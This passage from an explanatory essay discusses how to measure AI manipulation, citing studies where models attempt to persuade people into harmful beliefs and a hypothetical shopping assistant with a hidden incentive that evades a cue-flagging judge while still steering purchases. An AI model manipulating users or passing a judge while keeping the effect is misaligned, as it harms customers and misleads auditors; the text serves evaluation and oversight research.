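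Attempts also matter for practical reasons. A developer can check for them before releasing a model, when it has no users to affect. An attempt that fails with one person may work on another. A message that persuades one person in a thousand would look like a failure in a trial with 200 people, but it would persuade 100,000 people on a service with a hundred million users.

For the most dangerous topics, attempts are also all that researchers can ethically measure, because no ethics board would approve a study that tested whether a model could persuade participants to join a terrorist group. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models will often try to talk people into harmful beliefs or illegal actions when simply asked to.

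Flags that have little to do with effects can mislead the people who rely on them. Suppose a company trains its shopping assistant until a judge no longer finds any guilt trips or false deadlines, then reports that manipulation has fallen by two-thirds. If the assistant still has its hidden incentive, customers may be buying the wrong product just as often as before. The policy trials at Google DeepMind had a similar result, with less than a third as many cues but no significant difference in how many people changed their minds. Such flags would also lead an auditor with limited time to focus on clumsy attempts, which are the easiest to flag and quite possibly the least harmful.

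Measuring effects alone can't identify manipulation, because good advice changes minds too. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the neutral assistant improved nearly a third of the purchase decisions. A detector based only on large changes would have flagged many of its most useful conversations. Akbulut and colleagues named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a changed belief may result from honest arguments, manipulation or both.

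Sabour's results are easier to interpret because the researchers decided in advance which option was best for each person. They could then judge whether a change was warranted, at least for an invented customer with a fixed budget. Real users rarely have a known best option, and people can reasonably disagree about what a lonely person or a cautious investor ought to do.

A company that suspects its chatbot of manipulation could still run this kind of trial by randomly giving some users the current assistant and others a version without the suspicious instruction. It could then compare what the two groups buy, how many return their purchases, and how many are still satisfied a month later. Random assignment would show the instruction's average effect, but not which customers bought something because of it. An outside auditor usually can't run such a trial, because only the company can change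 the instructions.
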